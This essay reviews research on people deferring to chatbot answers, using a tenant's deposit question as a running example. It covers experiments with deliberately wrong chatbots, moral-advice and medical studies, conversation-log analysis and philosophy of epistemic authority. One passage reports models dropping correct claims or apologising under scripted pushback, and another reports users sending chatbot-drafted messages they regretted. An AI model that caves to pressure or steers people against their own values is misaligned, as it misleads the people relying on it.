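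Guingrich and colleagues illustrate the difference between belief offloading and ordinary cognitive offloading with someone new to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. In one version, the chatbot recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and the newcomer goes there and gradually becomes a regular. This is belief offloading. In the other version, the chatbot explains that Waitrose is closer but more expensive than Aldi, and the newcomer chooses Aldi. They call this ordinary cognitive offloading because the person still made the decision.

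By the counterfactual test, the second newcomer delegated too. He weighed price against distance himself, but he never checked the prices or distances, so he would have accepted wrong ones. Guingrich and colleagues focus mainly on who decides, but a person can make her own decision even if she would not have noticed errors in the information she used.

Conversely, suppose the tenant had never heard of the wear-and-tear rule before she asked the chatbot. She reads the statute, confirms the rule, acts on it and remembers it for years. The chatbot was a significant cause of her belief, so her case arguably meets all three conditions even though she evaluated the answer. Guingrich and colleagues could reply that the chatbot's endorsement is no longer why she believes the rule. That criterion is better, but stricter than the dependence condition they state.

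The two approaches do agree that a person's belief can be dependent even when she feels that she made up her own mind, because dependence concerns what caused the belief.

Confusingly, Guingrich and colleagues also use the term "belief delegation" for asking a chatbot to do research while keeping the final say. If the user checks the research before deciding, this is supported evaluation, which is nearly the opposite of delegation as defined by the counterfactual test.

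### Is surrender just automation bias?

Shaw and Nave say surrender goes beyond automation bias, which they describe as specific errors, such as following a wrong instruction. They describe surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating and take the AI's judgement as their own. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that in surrender, control shifts from the person to the AI, a distinction he said "didn't have a name before this paper".

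This case is partly convincing because researchers normally detect automation bias through mistakes, whereas a person can also surrender to a correct answer. If the tenant adopts a correct reply without thinking, she has made no error, but doing so still matters for how she'll handle the next reply. An operator can also follow an alarm without forming any new beliefs about how the machine works, while the tenant comes away with beliefs about deposit law that she may repeat to a friend.

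The older research was broader than Shaw and Nave suggest. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey described automation bias as a tendency to adopt automated advice without independent verification. This is very close to the definition of surrender, and it doesn't require the advice to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also applies the term "automation bias" to newer AI tools, including those used in medical diagnosis, without treating reliance on them as a separate phenomenon.

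The measurements overlap too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a proposal to measure automation bias by counting cases where a wrong recommendation overrides a person's initially correct judgement. Shaw and Nave also counted wrong answers that people followed, but they did not record what each person would have answered first, so the older automation bias method is, if anything, stricter.

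The theory of surrender covers more than automation bias, but its main measure does not. To show that surrender is distinct, researchers would need evidence that people stop deliberating even when the chatbot is right, or that they later mistake its reasoning for their own. Shaw and Nave found that people with access to the chatbot were more confident. This fits their theory, but people may also feel more confident because they consulted a source they consider reliable. For now, "surrender" is best understood as a useful name for automation bias when the automated advice is a complete answer to a question.

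### Applying the test to the tenant

The test is easy to apply when the tenant copies the reply without checking anything. Other cases are less clear.

A user might ask the chatbot, "Are you sure?" It may confirm its answer, or apologise and give a different one. This check is useful only if the chatbot is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If it confirms nearly every answer, or changes its answer whenever a user sounds doubtful, its reply is little evidence of whether the first answer was right. Two contradictory answers might still prompt the user to look elsewhere.

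Asking a second chatbot is better, because it may not make the same mistakes. But the two systems probably learned from much of the same text. If she again leaves out where she lives, both may also give her the rule for the wrong place.

Two independent sources can agree on a wrong answer even when one of them is a person, because some questions mislead both people and AI systems. Berger and colleagues examined cases in which an AI system was wrong and a person disagreed with it. They broke the tie with the judgement of a second person who had not seen the AI's answer, and that person sided with the AI 53% of the time.

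Or the tenant might read the three reasons and find them plausible. This counts as evaluation only if wrong reasons would seem less plausible to her. She would doubt a reply that gave landlords thirty years to send a bill, but she has no reason to find fourteen days more or less believable than thirty days, so she is delegating the question of the deadline. She can better judge the wear-and-tear reason, because she has seen the walls and can at least recognise a description that doesn't match them.

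If she opens the cited statute and reads it, she is evaluating the answer, but only partly. She would catch a wrong deadline or an invented penalty, but the statute might not settle whether her scuffs are ordinary wear. The chatbot also chose which statute to cite, and if it cited one from another region, the text could confirm every word of an answer that doesn't apply to her. She therefore also has to check that the statute applies in her region.

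If she instead forms her own view before asking, she can compare the answer with it, and a disagreement may make her stop. But she still has to decide which view is right.

Berger and colleagues studied how people respond to AI advice across ten datasets, with tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched 20% of the time. They were therefore only 14 percentage points more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. They seldom changed their minds at all, which largely explains why they rejected most of the right advice as well as most of the wrong advice.

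These tasks mostly involved choosing between two labels, and the tenant has much less to base a judgment on than a dermatologist does. If her first view is a guess, it will protect her from a wrong answer only when it is right.

Finally, she might delegate on purpose. Say she has looked up the chatbot's answers to a dozen earlier questions about renting in her area, found them all correct and decided not to check this one. By the test, this is still delegation, because nothing she did would expose an error in this answer. But she has evaluated the chatbot as a source. If it had often been wrong about local housing law, she would probably have noticed and would not have relied on it now.

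Delegation therefore need not be careless, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Some philosophers go further and defend pre-emption, which means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict instead of weighing them together.

### When the conversation and the final work differ

So far the tenant has asked one question and received one answer. But people often discuss a problem with a chatbot and then have to produce something from the discussion, such as a letter or homework. They may evaluate at one stage and delegate at the other.

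In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) studied this with 23 students in a first-year linear algebra course at an Israeli teacher education college. The students used chatbots for three homework tasks and handed in the full conversations along with their solutions. The 59 conversations contained 429 mathematical prompts.

The submitted work suggests that students delegated heavily to the chatbot. They handed in its text unchanged in 14 cases and with minor revisions in 39, together 90% of submissions. Many of the revisions only repaired formulas that the right-to-left Hebrew layout had scrambled.

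The conversations were more varied. Students asked the chatbot to solve a problem in about 26% of prompts, to explain something in 43%, and to check whether their own idea was correct in 28%. In 30 conversations, students mainly asked for explanations or checks of their own ideas, but 27 of those conversations led to a submission close to the chatbot's text.

One student, whom the researchers call Hanna, had to decide whether every square matrix (a square grid of numbers) is the sum of an upper triangular matrix and a lower triangular matrix. She asked the chatbot what decomposing a matrix meant, then what adding matrices meant, and then about a conjecture of her own. She asked for a solution only after these questions, and submitted it almost unchanged.

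Hanna may well have evaluated that solution. Once she knew how to add matrices, she could check whether the two that the chatbot gave her added up to the original. But the conversation doesn't show whether she did. Kontorovich and Wallach note that a prompt doesn't record what a student was thinking or why she asked. Their evidence therefore shows that a copied solution doesn't prove delegation, but not that the students who asked more questions would have caught a wrong answer.

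Students openly rejected the chatbot's mathematics in only 4 of the 429 prompts. This count is hard to interpret, because a student who doubts a reply may ask for clarification instead, and students who got correct replies had no errors to reject.

The few students whose submissions departed from the chatbot's mathematics show why rejection alone is not a sign of good judgement, which requires accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. One student received a reply with the false claim that a general square matrix cannot be the sum of a symmetric matrix and an upper triangular one. The student set the reply aside and tried to prove that every square matrix can be written as such a sum. Another student, Tamar, received a reply with the correct claim that every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and a skew-symmetric matrix, but with a faulty construction. Tamar used part of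 the construction to argue that the claim was false.

How students divided the work also seemed to depend on the task. Ten of the 15 who completed all three tasks changed the kind of prompt they used most. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and each task covered different mathematics, so the reason for the change is unclear. The students also knew that their teacher would read the conversations, which may have encouraged them to ask more questions.

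Kontorovich and Wallach argue that offloading also has to be judged against the user's goal. A student who wants to understand why two non-zero matrices can multiply to give zero might explore this with a chatbot until she is satisfied, and then let it write the solution. She has achieved her goal, though perhaps not her teacher's, if the teacher wanted her to practise writing proofs. Padmakumar and colleagues found something similar among the developers they studied. Developers with higher offloading scores generally understood the finished code less well, but one group with moderately high scores, who had used the AI to learn about programming tasks that were new to them, still understood it well.

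The tenant's goal matters in the same way. If she only wants to know whether it's worth sending her landlord a polite email, she can leave the deadline unchecked with little risk. If she decides to take him to court, she needs to check every legal claim in her statement, including any that the chatbot added while drafting it.

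## How often people follow wrong answers

Researchers can measure how often people act on a chatbot's mistakes only if they know which answers were wrong and what people did with them. They seldom know either outside the laboratory, so much of the best evidence comes from experiments in which they plant the mistakes. Shaw and Nave ran three such experiments with 1,372 people in total, and preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for all three before collecting data.

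### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people look past the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

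A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each question. Participants could ignore it or ask it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the instructions determined its answers.

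In Study 1, 121 people in a university laboratory worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of about 13 percentage points.

This is low for questions that anyone can check with a little arithmetic. These participants only had to add two prices, whereas the tenant would have to find the right statute to check the thirty-day deadline.

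People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access got 71.0% right on questions the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% right on those it was set to answer incorrectly. Both figures include questions for which they never consulted the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

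### How many of the errors the chatbot caused

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the wrong answer was always the intuitive error, which many people make without any help. For example, someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents, and gets the same answer from the chatbot, counts as having followed wrong advice even though she would have answered "ten cents" anyway.

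Shaw and Nave do not correct the follow rate for this, but a rough correction is possible from their figures. People working alone got 45.8% right, and people with a wrong chatbot got 31.5% right, a loss of 14.3 points. That loss is an average over all the questions on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, and people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If having access changed nothing on the other questions, the whole loss comes from the questions on which they did consult it:

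14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

Out of every 100 times that people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80 times. In about 27 of those cases they would have been right without the chatbot, and in the other 53 or so they would have been wrong anyway.

The assumption about the other questions is reasonable, because people in Study 2 who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it. But if knowing that help was available made people think less hard even on questions where they didn't ask for it, some of the loss happened on those questions, and the figure of 27 is too high.

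An effect of 27 points is still large. If the questions on which people consulted the chatbot were of average difficulty for them, they would have got about 46 in 100 right alone. On that assumption, wrong answers from the chatbot made them miss about six in ten of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

By the same figures, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time would average about 51% correct, slightly better than the 46% for people without access. The chatbot would have to be wrong on almost two thirds of the questions before access lowered their average score.

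That is possible only because people do so badly on these questions without AI. A wrong AI answer does more harm on questions that people would otherwise get right or leave blank. Many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants left questions blank when they had no AI.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

About half of the 485 participants in Study 2 had 30 seconds for each question. About half of the 450 participants in Study 3 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. In both studies, everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one question, which the researchers used to see how people did alone.

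The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's advice when they had consulted it.

| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

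In Study 2, people under a time limit followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. This difference deserves little weight, because the time limit had no statistically significant effect on how selective people were. Neither group was good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The 30-second time limit made people less accurate, but their accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right about as much as it did without the limit. On the question without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right under the limit when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%, so the gap was about 60 points in both cases. People using a correct chatbot under the limit still did far better than people answering alone with unlimited time.

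In Study 3, people given payment and feedback overrode wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. They were by far the best in the three studies at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Payment and feedback also made people much better at the questions in general, which weakens the evidence that motivated people can resist a wrong chatbot. Accuracy without the chatbot rose from 42.4% to 64.2%, while accuracy with a wrong chatbot rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. A wrong chatbot therefore left unpaid people about 12 points below their unaided accuracy and paid people about 19 points below theirs. The difference between 12 and 19 is uncertain because the unaided figures rest on one question per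 person, but there is no sign here that the motivated group lost less accuracy to the chatbot's errors. They probably overrode it more often because they more often knew the answer.

The study can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, since the same people got both. This matters for someone like the tenant, who has plenty of money at stake but nobody to tell her after each reply whether it was right.

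### Who follows wrong answers most

After the questions, participants rated their trust in AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and took a two-minute reasoning test. Shaw and Nave pooled all the cases in which someone had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, and compared people who followed that answer with people who rejected it and answered correctly.

Trust was the factor most strongly associated with following the wrong answer. The odds of following it were more than four times as high with each additional standard deviation of trust, about half as high with each additional standard deviation of enjoyment of thinking, and a little over a third as high with each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test. The results for enjoyment of thinking and reasoning were less consistent across studies. In Study 2, neither reliably predicted whether people followed the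 chatbot once they had consulted it.

Participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, and in Studies 1 and 2 they had not learned how often it was wrong. Someone who had just followed it on five questions might well have reported more trust than they felt beforehand. Trust may make people follow wrong answers, but following the chatbot could also increase trust, which would explain some of the association.

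### Advice that people resist

Shaw and Nave's participants worked on short puzzles that many of them found hard. People may be less willing to accept a chatbot's answer on questions where they already have views. Moral questions are a good way to test this. Because they have no agreed answers, researchers can't calculate a discrimination score, but they can still measure how much advice changes people's judgments and whether bad advice changes them less.

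In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people in the UK everyday dilemmas. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first experiment, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the stated source had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced their answers.

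The second experiment tested whether people discount advice from a chatbot that has already given them bad answers. The 490 participants first gave their own view of a dilemma and then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance. Participants then read AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and answered again.

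People noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version at −33 and the helpful one at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the researchers found no sign that this difference changed how much the final advice influenced them. If the tenant reacted in the same way, a few bad replies earlier in the day would not make her less likely to follow a plausible but wrong one about her deposit.

In the third experiment, 663 people used the helpful version, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it, another read a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the good reasons had no detectable further effect. The absurd reasons moved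 answers about 7 points in the opposite direction.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough", and look at the reasons mainly for signs that something is wrong. The results fit this conclusion, but people who saw only the recommendation may instead have thought of the main reason to sell the laptop online and found it persuasive, since anyone can work out from the dilemma that doing so brings in an extra $100. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the shift may come from people thinking about the question again.

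On either explanation, the participants were not easily swayed. Their views shifted by only 7 points on a 100-point scale, and they rejected obvious nonsense. But a wrong deadline in a reply about deposit law doesn't look like nonsense, so the ability to reject obvious nonsense would not help the tenant much.

People are also more reluctant to let an AI system act for them than to consult one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, then said which, if any, they would use for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

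Participants also wanted more from an adviser than agreement. In 40% of choices about whom to ask, they picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values would normally count against. Park and colleagues inferred from a questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, so some participants may have agreed with that recommendation. The choices were also hypothetical, and people who say they would not let an AI act for them may still send an AI-drafted letter without reading it closely.

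### Good suggestions that people leave out

People can also fail to use a chatbot when it is right. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions they had in mind, and decided how urgently the patient needed help, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

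The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they were given the full scenario directly. When participants described the scenarios to them, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

The first drop came partly from people leaving out information that the chatbot needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Similarly, the tenant didn't say where she lived.

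The second drop is more relevant here because the right suggestion was already on the screen. Roughly half or more of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The chatbots mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed about 1.3, of which 38.7% were correct. These figures suggest that participants were poor at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, since picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

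These participants therefore had much the same difficulty as Shaw and Nave's in telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the result was different. People who have this difficulty will accept errors when a chatbot gives them one confident answer, and will also discard some right answers when it gives them several possibilities.

The control group had 1.76 times the other participants' odds of identifying a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in judging urgency. About 43% of all participants chose the right level of urgency, compared with 56.3% for the chatbots alone.

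A few participants did evaluate what they read. Some steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. One deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. Another explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms would probably take more care. The models are also well behind today's, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users. But even with better models, people may still struggle to pick out good advice. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies, of radiologists reading chest X-rays and physicians making diagnoses. In both, doctors with AI help did worse than the AI alone, so even people with years of relevant training often fail to recognise when an AI system is right.

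### What people hand over in real conversations

Unlike experiments, in which researchers choose the questions, records of real conversations show what people ask chatbots for when nobody has given them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those where these risks hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the risks in the rest from "none" to "severe".

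The ratings for moral judgements and for actions come closest to measuring delegation. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's own summary of the research.

| Level | Moral judgements | Share of conversations | Decisions and actions | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 | The user seeks input on minor decisions but keeps authority | 1 in 47 |
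| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 | The user hands over some significant decisions or actions | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

With all levels combined, people handed over decisions or actions in about 3% of conversations. This is far below the rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers, but the figures don't conflict. Shaw and Nave's rates cover only cases in which someone had asked for an answer and received a wrong one. The 3% is a share of all conversations, about 40% of which involved software development.

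Sharma and colleagues also use a narrower definition of delegation than the counterfactual test. They focused on decisions that involve a person's values, and rated help with technical or low-stakes tasks as "none". If the tenant asked one question about deposit law and copied the answer into an email without checking it, she would probably be rated "none" or "mild" for actions, although by the counterfactual test she would have delegated the question completely. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept answers unchecked.

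The risk varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Anthropic puts the figure for legal and government topics at about 3%.

In the roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe delegation of actions, users most often asked for a complete message or script. They often replied "perfect" or said they would send it, and relatively few objected. Objections were rare partly because of how the researchers selected the conversations, since those in which a user argued with the chatbot's suggestions would have been less likely to be rated moderate or severe. These conversations are therefore weak evidence of how often users in general object.

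In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some users came back to say they regretted what they had done, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

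Users' ratings were a poor guide to potential harm. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average only when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values or judgement. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because people were delegating more or because different people were leaving ratings.

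These frequencies are approximate. Over 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The larger difficulty is that a conversation log doesn't show what the user does afterwards. The tenant might ask for a letter to her landlord, reply "perfect, I'll send this" and close the window. She may then send the letter unchanged, or she may look up the deadline it gives, find that it is wrong and throw the letter away. The log would be the same in both cases. The browsing records that Shi and colleagues collected suggest that few ChatGPT sessions lead directly to another website, but they would not capture a call to the housing office or a conversation with a friend who knows the law.

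The logs also don't record which answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave could calculate how often people followed wrong answers because they had decided in advance which answers would be wrong. To do the same for 1.5 million real conversations, someone would have to check the answers, and checking the answer to a question like the tenant's requires knowing where she lives.

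## When it is reasonable to follow an answer without checking it

Most people take the pills their doctor prescribes without reading the trials, and few would call them careless. Checking everything would take too much time, and would sometimes lead them to reject good advice. So although people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, whether they should trust it less also depends on how many right answers they would reject if they relied on their own judgement.

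Philosophers discussed this problem well before chatbots existed. They call one person an epistemic authority for another if the first is much better placed to know the truth about some subject. They mainly disagree about what the second person should do with her own reasons once she learns what the authority thinks.

### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski made it central to a theory of belief in 2012. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, calls it the track-record argument. It has roughly four premises:

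1. The source is right more often than the user on questions of this kind.
2. The user has good grounds for thinking so.
3. She wants the true answer.
4. If she always follows the source, she will be right as often as it is. If she also gives weight to her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule it, and she will be right less often.

She should therefore adopt the source's answer and let it replace her own reasons for and against.

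Suppose the tenant asks yes-or-no questions about renting, on which her own guesses are right 60% of the time and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is still right 60% of the time on the questions the chatbot gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on 58, with both right on 54 and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 42, and the chatbot will be right on 36 of those, or six in seven. She gets 90 right if she always follows the chatbot, but 82 or 83 if she goes with her own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random.

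Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that pre-empted reasons do not disappear and still support other beliefs on which the source has no authority. If the tenant defers on whether scuffs count as ordinary wear, she can still use her photographs of the walls to judge whether her landlord is honest. Deference can end. In Zagzebski's example, which Jäger repeats, a patient should stop treating her doctor as an authority if the doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills a day.

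The fourth premise is the weakest, because it assumes that the user can't tell when the source is wrong. If the tenant overruled the chatbot only on the six questions where she was right and it was wrong, she would get 96 out of 100.

Critics of pre-emption therefore usually defend a total-evidence view, on which a person treats the source's verdict as strong evidence and adds it to her own. The same numbers illustrate an argument for this view by Katherine Dormandy, which Jäger describes. When the tenant and the chatbot agree, they are right 54 times out of 58, or 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the chatbot overall. Her own guess is therefore useful evidence even after the chatbot has answered, but under pre-emption she would ignore it.

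Defenders of pre-emption reply that the authority has probably considered her reasons already, so she would count them twice. This double counting can't happen here because the errors in the example are independent, but it could easily happen if her guess came from the same websites the chatbot was trained on.

The two views usually lead to the same answer, though by different reasoning. If all she has is a guess that is right 60% of the time, it never outweighs a source that is right 90% of the time, so someone who weighs the evidence correctly also follows the chatbot every time. The views can lead to different answers when she has a reason much better than her usual ones. Some critics, such as Lackey (2016) in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, conclude that nobody should ever believe anything pre-emptively. Jäger's more moderate position, that pre-emption can be appropriate for someone who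 is clueless and knows the source is highly reliable, seems more sensible.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI and rejects "AI Preemptionism", his term for the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He sees the view's appeal, since some systems never get tired and are more accurate in a narrow field than any human expert.

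Lange thinks the usual objections are stronger when the source is an AI system. Because the system's overall record is so good, users may assume that its answer already reflects whatever they know. The answer may contain no sign of doubt to put them on guard, and the system may also influence what else they read. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis also has no other reasoning to replace it. This last objection fits image classifiers better than chatbots, which do give reasons, although those may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

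His alternative is a total-evidence view. By default the user defers to a system with a proven advantage, but she withholds or reconsiders if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

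This is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, because the user defers without weighing anything if none of the conditions holds. Zagzebski could also accept most of the exceptions. She defends pre-emption only where the user reasonably judges that the source is more likely to be right, and a user who has noticed repeated errors may no longer think so. The clearest disagreement is over the user's own independent reasons.

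The tenant meets at least two of the conditions. She has seen no record of the chatbot's accuracy on deposit law in her area, and she has information that it lacks, namely where she lives. On Lange's view, she should not simply defer to its reply.

Lange infers that few current systems qualify for deference, though some clinically validated medical-imaging tools come close. His requirements include sustained accuracy in the relevant domain, continuing checks on that accuracy and some way for users to notice failures. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote, but a more capable model meets only some of these requirements.

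### Can the user tell that the source is better?

The track-record argument requires the user to know only that the chatbot is more accurate than she is, and a few checked answers can be enough to establish this. In the earlier case, she looked up a dozen of the chatbot's answers about renting and found them all right. A chatbot that was right only 60% of the time, as she is, would get all twelve right about once in 460 attempts. One that was right 80% of the time would do so about once in 15. So she has strong evidence that it is more accurate than her own guesses and much weaker evidence that it is right 90% of the time.

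It is harder to decide which questions count as the same kind. She may have checked a dozen answers about notice periods in a place she named, but this question is about deposits and doesn't name a place. A chatbot could be right on 95% of rental questions that include a location and 40% of those that don't, so its average accuracy would be a poor guide to either kind. People usually know roughly where a plumber's knowledge ends, but a chatbot's limits are harder to see because it answers questions about every subject in the same confident prose.

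People can also make this judgement conscientiously and get it wrong. Jäger discusses Lackey's objection about someone who grew up among extremists and sincerely judges their leaders to be the most reliable guides. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities, because an authority must really be in a better position to know. This defends the definition of an authority, but as Jäger admits, it doesn't help anyone choose whom to follow.

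It is also awkward to assess a source on the evidence and then believe it on its authority, a tension that *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) examines. If the tenant knew enough law to grade the chatbot's legal answers, she would have little need for it. Jäger describes a partial solution proposed by Thomas Grundmann, which is to use tests that require no expertise in the subject. The tenant can ask whether other authorities disagree, whether the answer contradicts itself, and whether it implies something she independently knows to be false. These tests would expose some bad answers, but a wrong deadline could pass the last two.

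### Has it considered what she knows?

Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and took off without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

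Two defenders of pre-emption, Constantin and Grundmann, reply that an expert's authority ends where a layperson's own methods are just as good. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and someone looks up on a clear night and sees nothing, the astronomer no longer has authority on that question. Jäger objects that, oddly, the astronomer would then also lose authority when the person does see the comet. But both sides agree that the person may rely on their own eyes. Similarly, the tenant knows better than any chatbot whether a bill came in the post.

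A chatbot is easier to deal with than the flight instructor in that the user can tell it her reasons and ask again, as Lange recommends. This works only if she knows which facts matter, and participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often left out important ones. If the answer changes, she also has to work out whether it changed because of what she told the chatbot or merely because she objected.

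Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 models respond to objections. They asked 210 questions on subjects including health, law and history, then challenged each answer with scripted remarks such as "That's completely false." Across 32,340 responses, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18%, dropped it 15%, and almost never replaced it with a different one. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses, compared with 40% for a small, older DeepSeek model.

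The user's remarks contained no new facts, so a model that changed its answer was not responding to new evidence, although it may have corrected a real mistake. The researchers did not score whether the changes were improvements. Apologies were a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer, since 59% of explicit apologies came with the original claim intact. When the question asked for legal advice, 49% of responses deferred to someone else, often by recommending a lawyer, which makes it hard to treat those responses as final.

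The tenant will therefore learn more by adding a fact ("I live in Leeds and the lease ended on 1 March") than by saying she doubts the answer. If the chatbot then gives a different deadline, the new fact may be the reason, rather than her displeasure.

### What she understands afterwards

The track-record argument also rests on the assumption that the user only wants the true answer. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) rejects this assumption and contrasts the "Hobbesian" approach of pre-emption with a "Socratic" one, in which an authority also helps people see how their own reasons bear on the question. A good teacher doesn't want pupils to discard their reasoning and copy the answer, because then they wouldn't learn where they went wrong.

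If the tenant merely adopts the chatbot's conclusion about her deposit, she may be right and still be unable to respond when her landlord says that scratches are not scuffs. But this is an objection to how she used the chatbot, which is well suited to going through her reasons with her if she asks. Some answers also don't need to be understood. Someone who wants to know which bin a battery goes in loses little by deferring. The objection is strongest when people will face similar questions again and may lose some skill by deferring repeatedly.

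### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

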